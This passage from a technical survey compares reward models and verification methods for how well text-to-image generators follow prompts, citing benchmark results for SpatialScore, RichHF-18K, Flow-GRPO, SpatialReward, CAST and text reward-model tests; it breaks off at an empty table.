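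1. GPT-5 writes a prompt that places several objects in relation to one another, such as a frying pan on the left burner of a stove and a kettle on the right one.
2. GPT-5 changes one or more of the relations, for example by exchanging the pan and the kettle.
3. One of three strong generators produces an image from each version of the prompt.
4. Human reviewers discard the pair if the first image breaks a relation in the original prompt, or if the second image turns out to have the same layout as the first.

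The image from the original prompt always counts as the better one. The image-only part of the score doesn't cancel here, but it should be of little use in predicting which image is preferred, because both come from the same generator and neither is likely to be consistently prettier. A reward model could still learn to prefer ordinary scenes if GPT-5's changes tend to produce odder layouts. Training on each pair in both directions would prevent this, but the reviewers did not check whether the second image satisfied the altered prompt.

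SpatialScore is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It chose the correct image in 95.8% of the 365 test pairs, compared with 65.2% for HPSv3 and chance-level accuracy for the older reward models. GPT-5 reached 89.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.1%, so SpatialScore's lead over Gemini is two or three pairs. Tang and colleagues made the test pairs with the same procedure and generators as the training pairs, which favours SpatialScore.

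Without this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 60.2% when choosing between the two images, although it scored 97.0% on WhatsUp in the caption tests. WhatsUp's captions describe one position in a simple photograph, whereas Tang and colleagues' prompts describe several relations at once. A VLM that passes the simple caption tests can therefore still judge crowded scenes poorly.

RL with SpatialScore as the reward improved image generators. FLUX.1-dev's share of correct positions on GenEval rose from 19% to 37%, and its score on the spatial questions of DPG-Bench, a benchmark of complex prompts, rose from 87.1 to 93.2. Qwen-Image started higher on those DPG-Bench questions and rose from 92.0 to 95.8.

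Nobody has compared SpatialScore with Su and colleagues' reward model on the same test. Shared-image pairs are much easier to produce, since they need neither new images nor human review. Tang and colleagues' pairs train the model on the kind of images and prompts it will later score, but they cover only spatial relations and contain no separate signal about beauty.

### Errors that nobody altered

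Both training sets cover only errors that their developers thought of, but the results on other errors are partly encouraging. None of Su and colleagues' false captions changed an action, yet accuracy on actions in MJ-Bench rose by 6.9 points, compared with 4.4 points for attributes, which two of the five datasets targeted directly. None of the false captions simply added or replaced an object either, but Qwen3-2B improved on the SugarCrepe tests for both of those changes.

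A likely explanation is that the untuned VLM could already detect these errors. Before tuning, Qwen3-2B did slightly better on both SugarCrepe tests than after training with shared-image pairs. The pairs seem to keep the score dependent on the match between image and prompt in general, and so preserve abilities that preference tuning would otherwise weaken.

The retrained model did, however, learn something new about counting. It scored 11 points higher than the untuned model on CV-Bench's counting questions, but it had been trained on more than 10,000 counting examples from TallyQA. There is no comparable evidence that contrasted pairs improve an ability that the VLM lacks and the pairs don't cover.

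SpatialScore's training pairs altered relations between objects, but using it for RL also improved the generator's counting and colour accuracy. FLUX.1-dev's accuracy rose from 70% to 88% on GenEval's counting task and from 45% to 66% on two objects with different colours. This may be because a generator can get a scene with many objects in specified places right only if it includes every object and keeps them apart. SpatialScore's instructions to the VLM also include checking the colour and size of objects in their positions.

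FLUX.1-dev's score fell from 89.5 to 86.4 on the DPG-Bench dimension called "Other" and rose by between 1.9 and 3.3 points on the remaining four, although Tang and colleagues write that it improved on all five. This is a single training run, so the fall could be chance, but it is also the kind of loss to expect if a reward for relations gives other requirements less weight.

The evidence is most limited for peripheral content. Neither Su and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues systematically altered style or tested whether the reward model detects a missing style or a missing detail from the end of a long prompt. A language model could easily write such contrasts, for example by replacing "on a wet street" with "on a kitchen table". TextNorm's prompts already do this for other errors, but somebody would still have to decide which kinds of contrast to request.

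### Marking what is wrong with an image

Instead of constructing errors, developers can ask people to point out the ones that generators actually make. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected such annotations for about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. Their dataset, RichHF-18K, contains three kinds of feedback on each image:

- **Points on the image.** Annotators click on places that look implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and separately on places that don't match the prompt. Each point stands for a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height.
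- **Misaligned keywords.** Annotators click on the words of the prompt that the image leaves out or gets wrong.
- **Four scores.** Annotators rate plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5.

Three people annotated each image. Liang and colleagues averaged their scores, chose keywords by majority vote, and turned the points into a heatmap that is strongest where the annotators agreed. The work took about 3,000 hours, or a little over three minutes for each annotator to label one image.

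The keywords matter most for composition. Annotators marked a wrong colour or action by clicking on both the word and the place in the image, but they clicked only on the word for a missing object, a wrong count or a wrong position. A missing plate has no location, and if an image shows four cups instead of three, no single cup is the error. The heatmaps therefore contain almost no information about counts and positions. Coverage of peripheral content is also limited, because Liang and colleagues excluded prompts of more than 20 words.

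They trained one model to predict all of this feedback. It divides the image into patches, converts the patches and words into vectors, and processes them together so that the representation of each can depend on the others. One part of the network produces the heatmaps and another produces the four scores. A text decoder rewrites the prompt with a marker after each misaligned word. Given an image of a black cat and the prompt "a yellow cat", the decoder should put a marker after "yellow". The training loss is a weighted sum of the errors on the heatmaps, scores and text.

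The model predicted appearance better than composition. Its plausibility scores correlated with human ratings at 0.69 in the better of two versions, but its prompt-match scores correlated at only 0.49, which is still higher than PickScore's 0.35. The correlation between predicted and human heatmaps was 0.56 for implausible regions and 0.21 for misaligned ones. The model found about 34% of the words that annotators had marked as misaligned, so a reward based on these keyword predictions would miss about two thirds of the marked errors. Annotators had marked about 61% of the words that the model flagged. For the prompt "Two cats watering roses in a greenhouse", annotators marked "two", "watering" and "greenhouse", and the model missed "watering".

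Liang and colleagues then used the predictions to improve Muse, a generator that had not produced any of the annotated images. They generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, kept the one with the highest predicted plausibility if it scored above 0.8, and fine-tuned Muse on these images. Six people compared the results on 100 new prompts. They found the new version's image more plausible in 52% of comparisons, less plausible in 17%, and about the same in the rest. Liang and colleagues also used the heatmap of implausible regions to select which parts of an image Muse should redraw.

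These experiments used the plausibility predictions, and human raters judged only plausibility, so the results don't show whether detailed feedback improves composition. Liang and colleagues suggest using the misaligned words and the heatmaps as training signals for the generator, but leave this to future work.

*STAR* and *ToPO* direct training towards particular parts of an image, but they locate those parts using the generator's attention instead of human annotations. Their gains on GenEval therefore support more targeted training in general, but do not show that detailed annotations are worth their cost.

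### When detailed labels did worse

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports the main negative result. It compares reward models trained on one overall rating per image with reward models that also learned from labels for separate attributes. The first type predicted the overall rating directly from fixed image and text vectors. The second first predicted the attributes, then combined them in a weighted sum to predict the overall rating.

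Their first experiment used about 5,000 images, each rated by nine people for how satisfied they would be with it as a phone background, a T-shirt print or a presentation slide. AI models supplied all the detailed labels, which covered up to twelve attributes. Eight described the image, such as "distorted", "bright" and "funny". The other four described how well it matched the verbs, adjectives, nouns and relations in the prompt.

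The reward model trained on overall ratings alone predicted held-out ratings better than the two-stage models did when all were trained on the same number of images. Its advantage was larger when they had the same budget, assuming every label costs the same. Adding the four prompt-related attributes to the eight image attributes improved the two-stage models, but not enough to match the model trained on overall ratings alone.

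Collins and colleagues also had people compare the images that each reward model selected. People preferred the choice of the model trained on overall ratings 25.6% of the time, preferred the two-stage model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure 49.5% of the time. Although the models differed greatly in how well they predicted ratings, people preferred their choices about equally often.

Detailed labels also took less time than assumed. An overall comparison took people 52.7 seconds on average, while most single attributes took 13 to 24 seconds. Judging all eight image attributes took about 186 seconds, which is 3.5 times as long as one overall judgment rather than the eight times implied by assuming that every judgment takes equally long.

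The second experiment tested whether the first had used the wrong attributes. Collins and colleagues replaced human ratings with an artificial rule that called an image good or bad depending on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. They then trained reward models with different sets of attributes:

- With exactly the three attributes in the rule, the two-stage model did better than the one trained on overall labels.
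- With the three correct attributes and the five others, it did about as well as with the three alone, so the additional labels would have been wasted money.
- With only the five attributes that the rule didn't use, its accuracy fell sharply, well below that of the model trained on overall labels.

Detailed labels help when they include what determines the final judgment, but can do harm when they replace it with something else. A two-stage model is especially vulnerable because a factor missing from its list of attributes can affect the score only through the attributes on the list. A model trained on overall ratings can still learn the effect of a factor that nobody has named.

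None of the detailed training labels in the experiments came from people, so the results don't show that detailed human feedback is worse. Collins and colleagues list the lack of detailed human labels and the simple structure of the two-stage model as possible reasons for the negative result. RichHF-18K's labels do come from people, but Liang and colleagues did not compare them with an equal budget of overall ratings.

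For composition, the choice of target matters even more. The first experiment tested how well each model predicted people's satisfaction with an image. If raters didn't mind a fourth cup on their phone background, detecting it would not improve a reward model's score on this test. The weighted sum also dilutes a failed relation among the other attributes, as averaging does with long prompts. Detailed labels can help a reward model detect a wrong relation, but they protect against neglect only if the final score also falls substantially when the relation is wrong.

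## Rewards that check each requirement separately

A developer can use software to check each requirement separately and reward the generator for each one it meets, instead of training a reward model to detect wrong relations. For the cups prompt, an object detector can count the cups and compare their position with the plate's, or a VLM can answer one question per requirement. Each failed check lowers the reward by a known amount. But a requirement that nobody turned into a check has no effect on the reward, and the reward is only as reliable as the detector or VLM that runs the checks.

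### GenEval's detector as a reward

The best-known example is in *Flow-GRPO*. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts made from GenEval's templates, with GenEval's own detector and colour classifier as the reward. If a prompt asks for $N_{\text{ref}}$ objects and the detector finds $N_{\text{gen}}$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}.$$

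If a prompt asks for four cups, an image with three or five earns $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$, and an image with two earns 0.5. On prompts about position or colour, an image earns part of the reward for containing the right objects and the rest if the position or colour is also right.

GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95% overall, from 24% to 99% on position, from 50% to 95% on counting, and from 52% to 86% on two objects with different colours. The same detector was used for both the reward and the test, so some of the gain could be adaptation to the detector. But scores also rose on T2I-CompBench++, which uses other models for scoring, from 28.5 to 54.5 for 2D positions and from 59.3 to 67.5 for counts.

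The detector doesn't check how good the picture looks. GenEval accuracy was 95% with or without a KL penalty, but without the penalty an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With it, the score was 4.01.

### One RL image against several ordinary ones

Best-of-n might achieve the same result without any training. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared best-of-n with training, using the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the generator that Liu and colleagues had trained on GenEval's reward. The test used 398 new prompts in GenEval's style. Of these, 258 combined objects that GenEval's detector can recognize in harder ways than the training prompts did, and 140 used everyday objects that it can't recognize.

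The answer depends on whether the prompt asks for a position. On the 79 prompts that do, one image from the RL-trained generator was right 92% of the time, while a person looking through eight images from the original generator found a correct one for only 52% of prompts. On the other 319 prompts, three images from the original generator were enough to match one from the RL-trained generator (76.2% against 75.9%). One person judged each series of images from the original generator in order, which may have made the judgments more lenient. That leniency would favour the original generator, so it can't explain the gap on positions.

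The pattern was the same regardless of which selector chose the image. The table shows the human-judged accuracy of best-of-n minus that of a single RL image, in percentage points.

| Who picks among the ordinary images | Images | Prompts without a position | Prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM with 8 billion parameters, first check | 16 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| The same VLM, second check | 16 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
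| VLM with 38 billion parameters | 16 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| "Perfect" picker, which knows the automatic verdicts | 8 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| "Perfect" picker | 32 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person | 8 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

These six rows share prompts and images, so they aren't independent confirmations. Still, none shows RL behind on positions or clearly ahead on anything else.

The original generator seldom draws the requested layout, so on position prompts there is often no correct image to pick. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) found the same on GenEval's official prompts, where the original generator got relations right in 16% of its images and the RL version in 94%. Bhatnagar identified 20 prompts that only the RL generator solved within 128 tries, 13 of them about positions. Even after 1,024 tries, the original generator had solved only ten of the 20.

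On the remaining prompts, the main limit is the picker, and the choice of reward model matters a great deal. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both passed it. Across all 398 prompts, 41.2% of single ordinary images were correct. Choosing the best of 16 images by PickScore raised this to 46.5%, and choosing with the smaller VLM, which answered one yes-or-no question about the whole prompt, raised it to 58.8%. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, so PickScore achieved about 15% of the possible improvement and the VLM about half.

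The GenEval training took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, so RL uses less total compute than best-of-16 after about 267,000 prompts. RL also made the images less varied. By one measure, 32 images generated from the same prompt contained the equivalent of 3.1 clearly different images after RL, compared with 4.3 before.

### Detectors and VLMs err in opposite directions

The automatic judges disagreed about how best-of-16 compared with one RL image, so Bhatnagar had people label the same 796 images. By the human labels, best-of-16 with the smaller VLM was 5.5 points behind. A detector-based judge put it 10.8 points behind, and a VLM judge put it 0.5 points ahead.

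The detector judge passed 89.7% of the correct RL images but only 78.9% of the correct images from best-of-16. Most of the difference came from prompts about colours, where the judge used the same CLIP classifier as GenEval's reward. Replacing the classifier did not remove the bias, so RL may have taught the generator a more general way of drawing objects that detectors recognize. The VLM judge passed 95.0% of the correct images from both sources, but it also passed 34.7% of the wrong images from best-of-16, compared with 18.8% of the wrong RL images. Another VLM had already picked each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the wrong ones probably had errors that VLMs tend to miss.

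Only the VLM judge's deviation from people was significant after correction for multiple tests. But both judges' deviations arose because a judge similar to the reward favours the trained generator, while one similar to the picker favours best-of-n. Many comparisons between rewards in this field rely on a single automatic judge of one of these two types.

### Outside GenEval's templates

GenEval's rewards come from prompts such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear". Tang and colleagues, who built SpatialScore, trained FLUX.1-dev on the GenEval reward and tested it on two benchmarks that have a short and a long version of each prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

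| Test | Wording | FLUX.1-dev | After training on GenEval's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF-Bench, basic relations | Short | 76.9 | 85.1 |
| TIIF-Bench, basic relations | Long | 75.8 | 57.7 |
| UniGenBench++, 2D layout | Short | 76.6 | 72.6 |
| UniGenBench++, 2D layout | Long | 81.9 | 44.5 |

The generator got better at some relations in short prompts and much worse at them in long ones. Training on SpatialScore, which used longer prompts, improved all four results. The decline may therefore be due less to the reward than to the narrow range of prompts it can handle. This is one training run on one generator, but a drop of 37 points is too large to ignore. The result also limits how widely Bhatnagar's findings apply, since all 398 prompts in that study followed GenEval's wording.

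A detector can also misjudge an image because one object covers part of another. Tang and colleagues show examples of this in which a VLM judges the image correctly. If one of three cups stood half behind another and the detector missed it, a correct image would earn 0.67 instead of 1. Training would then favour cups standing well apart, whether or not that made a better picture.

GenEval's reward can't score objects unknown to the detector, but the skills a generator learns from it carry over to them. Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object, and accuracy on 20 others rose from 64% to 90%. A generator trained on counts from two to four also improved on counts of five and six, from 13% to 48%. On Bhatnagar's 140 prompts with unknown objects, the automatic judges rated 92.8% of images correct, up from 67.1%.

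The detector's drift from human judgement is more serious in a reward than in a benchmark, because each wrongly failed image pushes training in the wrong direction. Bhatnagar found that GenEval's official code and the reward version passed only 56–70% of the best-of-16 images that people called correct, compared with 81–86% of the RL images they called correct. The GPT-5.5 audit in *EPIC* overturned most of GenEval's failures, and the disagreements included colours, counts and positions.

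### Questions written from the prompt

A VLM can check requirements that have no fixed template, provided that something first turns the prompt into questions. TIFA, a method from 2023, has a language model write questions and expected answers for each prompt. A second model then answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. DSG, short for Davidsonian Scene Graph, limits each question to one fact. As *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) describes it, DSG also records which questions depend on which others. The cups prompt could produce these eight:

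| Question | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Are there cups? | – |
| 2. Are there three cups? | 1 |
| 3. Are the cups red? | 1 |
| 4. Is there a plate? | – |
| 5. Is the plate blue? | 4 |
| 6. Are the cups to the left of the plate? | 1 and 4 |
| 7. Is there a street? | – |
| 8. Is the street wet? | 7 |

If the image has no plate, questions 5 and 6 make no sense, but a VLM may answer "yes" to them anyway. The image would then score 7/8. DSG counts a question as failed if any question it depends on has failed, so the score drops to 5/8.

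This is the first reward described so far that would reliably account for the wet street, because its questions cover backgrounds as easily as objects. The score still depends on the VLM answering correctly, and splitting a prompt doesn't help a VLM that can't count. The questions also cover only whether requested things are present, so an image with an unrequested dog on the street would pass all eight.

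### SpatialReward and unwanted content

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialReward*, combine detectors with a VLM and add a penalty for things that should not be there. A fine-tuned VLM first turns the prompt into two lists, one of constraints that the image should satisfy and one of constraints that it should not. Specialized models then check objects, colours, orientation, depth and written text. For counts, they use

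$$r = e^{-|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|},$$

so one cup too few earns 0.37 whether the prompt asked for four cups or ten. Liu and colleagues' formula would give 0.75 and 0.90. Another VLM receives the detected boxes and the results of these checks, and reasons step by step about whether each relation holds. The final reward adds up the scores for wanted constraints and subtracts those for unwanted ones.

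The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the same spatial prompts with several different rewards. Their own benchmark, SpatRelBench, includes orientation, depth and text placement. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | GenEval, position | GenEval, overall | SpatRelBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28 | 67 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24 | 61 | 26 |
| PickScore | 31 | 74 | 24 |
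| ImageReward | 70 | 80 | 30 |
| UnifiedReward | 81 | 89 | 33 |
| SpatialReward | 98 | 95 | 42 |

Training on PickScore improved overall accuracy but hardly changed position accuracy, as the earlier tests predict. Surprisingly, training on ImageReward raised position accuracy from 28% to 70%, even though ImageReward was at chance on positions in the caption tests and on Tang and colleagues' image pairs. Including more of the requested objects can't account for a rise that large. Zhou and colleagues don't explain it, and until someone repeats the run, it counts against the idea that a reward's accuracy on captions reliably predicts what a generator learns from it.

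Removing the detectors from SpatialReward lowered overall GenEval accuracy from 95.2% to 70.3%. Removing the penalty for unwanted content lowered it to 90.5%, and removing step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 94.2%. Both benchmarks also rely on detectors, which favours a reward built on them. SpatialReward matched human judgments on 79% of 500 images, compared with 74% for the best alternative.

### Rubrics learned from preferences

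Separate checks can also cover general qualities that no prompt mentions. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn a list of such rules, called a rubric, from only 256 preference pairs:

1. A VLM looks at each pair, explains why people preferred one image, and turns the explanation into rules that could apply to other images.
2. A second VLM scores both images under every rule, using its probability of answering "yes".
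3. A regression finds the weights with which the rules best predict people's choices. It has a penalty that sets the weights of weak or redundant rules to zero, and only the rules with the largest positive weights survive.
4. The first VLM examines pairs that the weighted rules still rank wrongly and proposes new rules, and the cycle repeats.

The reward is the weighted sum of the scores. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, this reward matched human preferences on 62.5% of the pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. When the same VLM scored images one at a time without a rubric, it reached 58.0%, with half credit for ties.

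In an example from Kao and colleagues, the prompt described a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 training steps on HPSv3, which gives a single preference score, the generator added a person nobody had requested, and HPSv3 still scored the image highly. The generator trained on the rubric kept the hat, the snowball and their arrangement. Questions written only from the prompt might have missed the added person, since the prompt didn't mention one.

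The rubric also protected requested styles, which are peripheral content that most of the other rewards ignore. On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, HPSv3 training lowered the style score from 87.6 to 81.2, while rubric training raised it to 90.0. Relations benefited less consistently. With rubric training, the relation score rose from 66.8 to 71.8 on the same prompts but fell from 73.5 to 69.8 on the long prompts of TIIF-Bench, slightly lower than after HPSv3 training.

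This may be because the weights come from preference pairs. If relations decide few of the pairs, a rule about relations predicts few choices, so the regression will probably give it little weight. The rules make the reward easy to read, so a developer could notice the low weight and raise it by hand. *RubricRL* (2025) avoids the dependence on past choices by writing a new checklist for every prompt, with criteria such as counts, attributes, legible text and realism. Someone still has to decide how much weight each criterion gets.

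### Adding or multiplying the checks

Suppose a VLM scores two images on the six atoms of "three red cups to the left of a blue plate". Image A gets 0.98 on five atoms and 0.10 on the count. Image B gets a less confident 0.80 on all six.

| | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Image A, wrong count | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Image B, probably all right | 0.80 | 0.26 |

Averaging the scores ranks the image with the wrong count first, whereas multiplying them ranks it second. GenEval 2's geometric mean always ranks images of the same prompt in the same order as the product. A reward meant to prevent neglect should therefore multiply the scores for each requirement or combine them in a similar way.

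Multiplying has a drawback during training, however, because it mostly rewards complete success and gives little credit for partial progress. Suppose a group of four images has one that is fully correct, one with a single failed atom, and two with two failed atoms each, and that failed atoms score 0.1 and the others 1. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the image with one failure gets an advantage of 0.30, so training reinforces it. If the reward is the product, its advantage is −0.43, close to the −0.65 of the two worse images.

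Complete success is rare on complex prompts. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that FLUX.1-dev's GenEval 2 score falls from 61.4 on prompts with three atoms to 8.7 on those with seven or more. More checks also make at least one checking error more likely. If a VLM wrongly fails 5% of correct atoms, independently of one another, a perfect image passes every check 74% of the time when there are six atoms, but only 36% of the time when there are twenty.

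Some evidence suggests that partial credit helps with difficult prompts. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, the original generator failed all 32 attempts at each of 31 relation prompts. After training on GenEval's reward, 93% of images for those prompts were correct, compared with 31% for 16 prompts testing other skills that the generator had also always failed. The paper attributes this difference partly to the way the reward splits a relation into drawing both objects and arranging them. Relation prompts also made up about 41% of the training mix, so the extra training on them may explain some of the difference.

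### One advantage per atom in CAST

Combining atom scores into a single number, whether by sum or product, hides which atom failed. Yu and Lu's *CAST*, which also measured how narrowly PickScore spreads on strong generators, keeps the atom scores separate. It standardizes the scores for each atom $k$ over the group, as *Flow-GRPO* does with whole-image scores, which gives image $i$ a separate advantage $A_k^{(i)}$ for each atom.

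The VLM's attention then provides a heatmap $w_{k,p}$, which shows how strongly the words for atom $k$ relate to each small patch $p$ of image $i$. The heatmaps turn the advantages into a separate training signal for every patch:

$$M_p^{(i)} = \sum_k A_k^{(i)}\, w_{k,p}^{(i)}.$$

Suppose an image has the right count, with an advantage of 1, but the wrong position, with an advantage of −1. Adding them gives 0, so the generator learns nothing from the image. Heatmaps can instead weight each advantage by region. If the count heatmap is 1.5 around the cups and 0.5 around the plate, and the position heatmap is the reverse, the signal becomes $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ around the cups and $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$ around the plate. Training then keeps the cups and changes the plate.

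Yu and Lu apply this only in the early steps of denoising, because an image's layout is largely fixed after the first 10–20% of steps. Bhatnagar's results independently support that choice. On 33 prompts where RL had helped a lot, using the RL generator for the first 8 of 40 steps and the original one for the rest kept 89% of the gain.

An ablation on FLUX.2-dev separates the effects of the method's parts. All trained versions used the same prompts, and each generated its own 2,048 images during training.

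| Training | GenEval 2 average |
|---|---|
| None | 83.16 |
| *Flow-GRPO* on an aesthetic score | 81.85 |
| *Flow-GRPO* on the average of all atoms | 84.54 |
| One advantage per atom, no heatmaps | 85.12 |
| One advantage per atom, heatmaps shuffled between atoms | 85.00 |
| *CAST* | 85.95 |

Shuffling the heatmaps removed their benefit, so the benefit depends on each advantage reaching the right region. The aesthetic score depends only on the image, and training on it made the generator worse at following prompts.

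The gains are modest on the full benchmark, partly because many of its prompts are already easy for these generators. On 50 hard prompts, *CAST* and *Flow-GRPO* used the same atoms, but the improvement over the untrained generator was larger with *CAST*, by a factor of 1.93 for FLUX.2-dev and 3.07 for Qwen-Image-2512. Position scores improved less evenly, rising from 73.3 to 76.9 for FLUX.2-dev but only from 59.6 to 60.5 for Qwen-Image-2512.

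The main weakness of this evidence is that the same VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, supplied the rewards and graded the results. Scores on a separate benchmark of general quality rose by only about 0.6 points for both generators, which shows that the training did no obvious harm but is little evidence about composition. Like the human heatmaps in RichHF-18K, these heatmaps have no region for a missing plate, so it is unclear where to apply the negative advantage for it. The training prompts covered objects, counts, attributes and spatial relations, but not style or most backgrounds.

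### Separate rewards for the prompt and for looks

Developers also want attractive images, which none of these checks guarantees. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe how the team behind a large commercial generator combined the two aims. They fine-tuned VLMs to give three separate scores:

- **Alignment** covers only how well the image follows the prompt. The VLM considers objects and counts first, then attributes, then spatial relations, then actions and poses. An image that fails at the top level can't get a high score, however well it does on the rest.
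- **Aesthetics** covers composition, light and texture.
- **Portrait quality** covers attractive faces, realistic skin and hair, and correct anatomy.

Each VLM learned from scores that people gave to single images, not from preference pairs. Xu and colleagues had also collected pairs, and had told raters to put the match to the prompt above everything else. They observe that good generators usually produce two faithful images, so raters still choose by texture and beauty. This observation directly supports the view that preference pairs contain little information about composition.

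They standardize each score within the group, as GDPO does, and add the scores with weights that depend on the type of prompt. But the cap on failed images applies only within the alignment score, so the other scores can still outweigh a failure. Suppose a prompt asks for a woman holding three cups, and the weights are 0.4 for alignment and 0.3 each for aesthetics and portrait quality. A beautiful image with four cups might have standardized scores of −1 for alignment, 1.5 for aesthetics and 1 for portrait quality. Its total advantage is $-0.4 + 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.35$, so training would reinforce it despite the extra cup. Applying the cap to the total would prevent this.

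On Qwen-Image-Bench, training raised the overall score from 55.23 to 57.84. Alignment with the prompt rose by 1.64 points, much less than creative generation (6.72) or realism (4.29). In public votes between pairs of images, the generator's Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193. Xu and colleagues did not test the generator without the cap or with a single combined reward, and they don't report results for counts and relations separately, so it is unknown how much the layered design contributed to composition.

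A generator trained on several rewards can do nearly as well on each as one trained on that reward alone. *PromptRL* (2026) trained one generator on GenEval's reward, text rendering and PickScore together. The generator reached 93% on GenEval, compared with 97% for one trained only on GenEval's reward, and the gaps on the other two rewards were even smaller.

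## The same gaps in reward models for text

Reward models for language usually learn from preference pairs too, but people, or sometimes stronger models, compare two written answers instead of two images. This leads to the same weakness, because if the longer and tidier answer usually wins, a reward model can fit most pairs by scoring the answer without using the prompt.

The architecture of text reward models removes one cause of blind spots. They use a language model to read the prompt and answer as one sequence, rather than compressing each into a vector before comparing them, so they can relate any word of the answer to any word of the prompt. Their input limit is also usually thousands of tokens, compared with 77 for CLIP. CLIP's failure to match colours with objects therefore has no direct counterpart in these models. Preference data still influences their scores, but through length,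 formatting and tone instead of beauty, as in image models.

| Blind spot in images | Closest test for text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A reversed relation | Score a solution under its own question and under a changed one | The changes replace numbers or whole questions, not relations |
| A missing style | Compare four answers under prompts that each suit one of them | The prompts often imply a style without naming it |
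| A wrong count | Compare answers that keep and break an explicit constraint | Code can check many constraints exactly |
| An error in a beautiful image | Compare a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one | Length and formatting replace visual appeal |
| A missing background detail | Delete one fact from a text | The tests cover language models acting as judges |

### Removing or changing the question

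Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that score solutions to math problems. In some runs they removed the question, replaced its numbers with random ones, or swapped in the question from another problem. In others they kept the question and removed the first half of the solution's steps, the last half, or all the steps, leaving only the final answer. Of the cuts, removing the question generally changed the scores least, and removing all the steps changed them most.

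They also ran best-of-n with the edited inputs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model chose among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and an 8-billion-parameter RLHFlow model chose among 8 solutions from the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B.

| Input to the reward model | Qwen, best of 16 | Llama, best of 8 |
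|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |

With the question removed from the reward model's input, selection still gained 1.7 points for Qwen, compared with 2.1 when the question was included, and 7.4 points for Llama, compared with 10.4. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score a solution more on its internal coherence than on whether it solves the problem.

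Their results partly contradict this. A solution usually repeats the facts it uses, as in "three cups at 4 euros each cost 12 euros", so removing the question deletes little information. Changing the question is closer to the caption test for images, and it did affect the scores. Putting random numbers in the question changed the scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Pairing solutions with questions from other problems made the Llama results slightly worse than using no selection. A reward model that ignored the question would have chosen the same solutions despite these changes.

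These reward models also learned from solutions labelled right or wrong, so the results may not hold for models trained on preferences. There is good evidence that the scores of preference-trained models depend at least roughly on the prompt. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model alter prompts slightly and collected answers to the altered versions. A reward model then had to pick the one answer to the original prompt from a set of four. The best reward models succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the wrong answers were generally unresponsive, though, so a reward model could reject them without using the details of the prompt.

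Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." The correlation between the average score for each prompt's answers and their average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the scorer, to between −0.03 and 0.15. Answers to the same prompt still received similar scores, which fits the idea that an answer reveals much of its question.

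None of these tests isolates a reversed relation, such as who owes money to whom. The test with random numbers comes closest to the left-and-right result for images, and the reward models did react in that test.

### Four answers, each right for one prompt

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built the closest text equivalent of shared-image pairs. They generated four clearly different answers to one request, varying how formal, concise, technical, objective and structured each was. A language model then wrote four prompts, each suited to only one of the answers. In one example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a safety workshop for teenagers.

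Under this design, a reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly 50% of the comparisons right, however strongly it favoured one style. It would rank the four answers in the same order every time. When the right answer is ranked first, the model gets all three comparisons right, and when it is ranked second, third or fourth, the model gets two, one or none right, for a total of 6 out of 12. It would pick the right answer out of four exactly 25% of the time.

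The best of 24 models reached 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on picking one of four. An older reward model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, got 62.68% on pairs. So requesting a style affects these models' scores, but in many cases their learned preferences still determine which answer scores highest. Labeling errors may explain part of the shortfall, because language models labeled which answer suited which prompt and people checked only a fifth of the 1,097 cases.

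### Counts and other explicit constraints

For another part of *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues added one precise constraint to each of 160 prompts, such as "Answer without the letter u". Only one of the four answers to each prompt satisfies the constraint. Code checks whether an answer does, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement. The table compares the results, in percent, with those for off-topic answers.

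| Scorer | Off-topic answers | Precise constraints |
|---|---|---|
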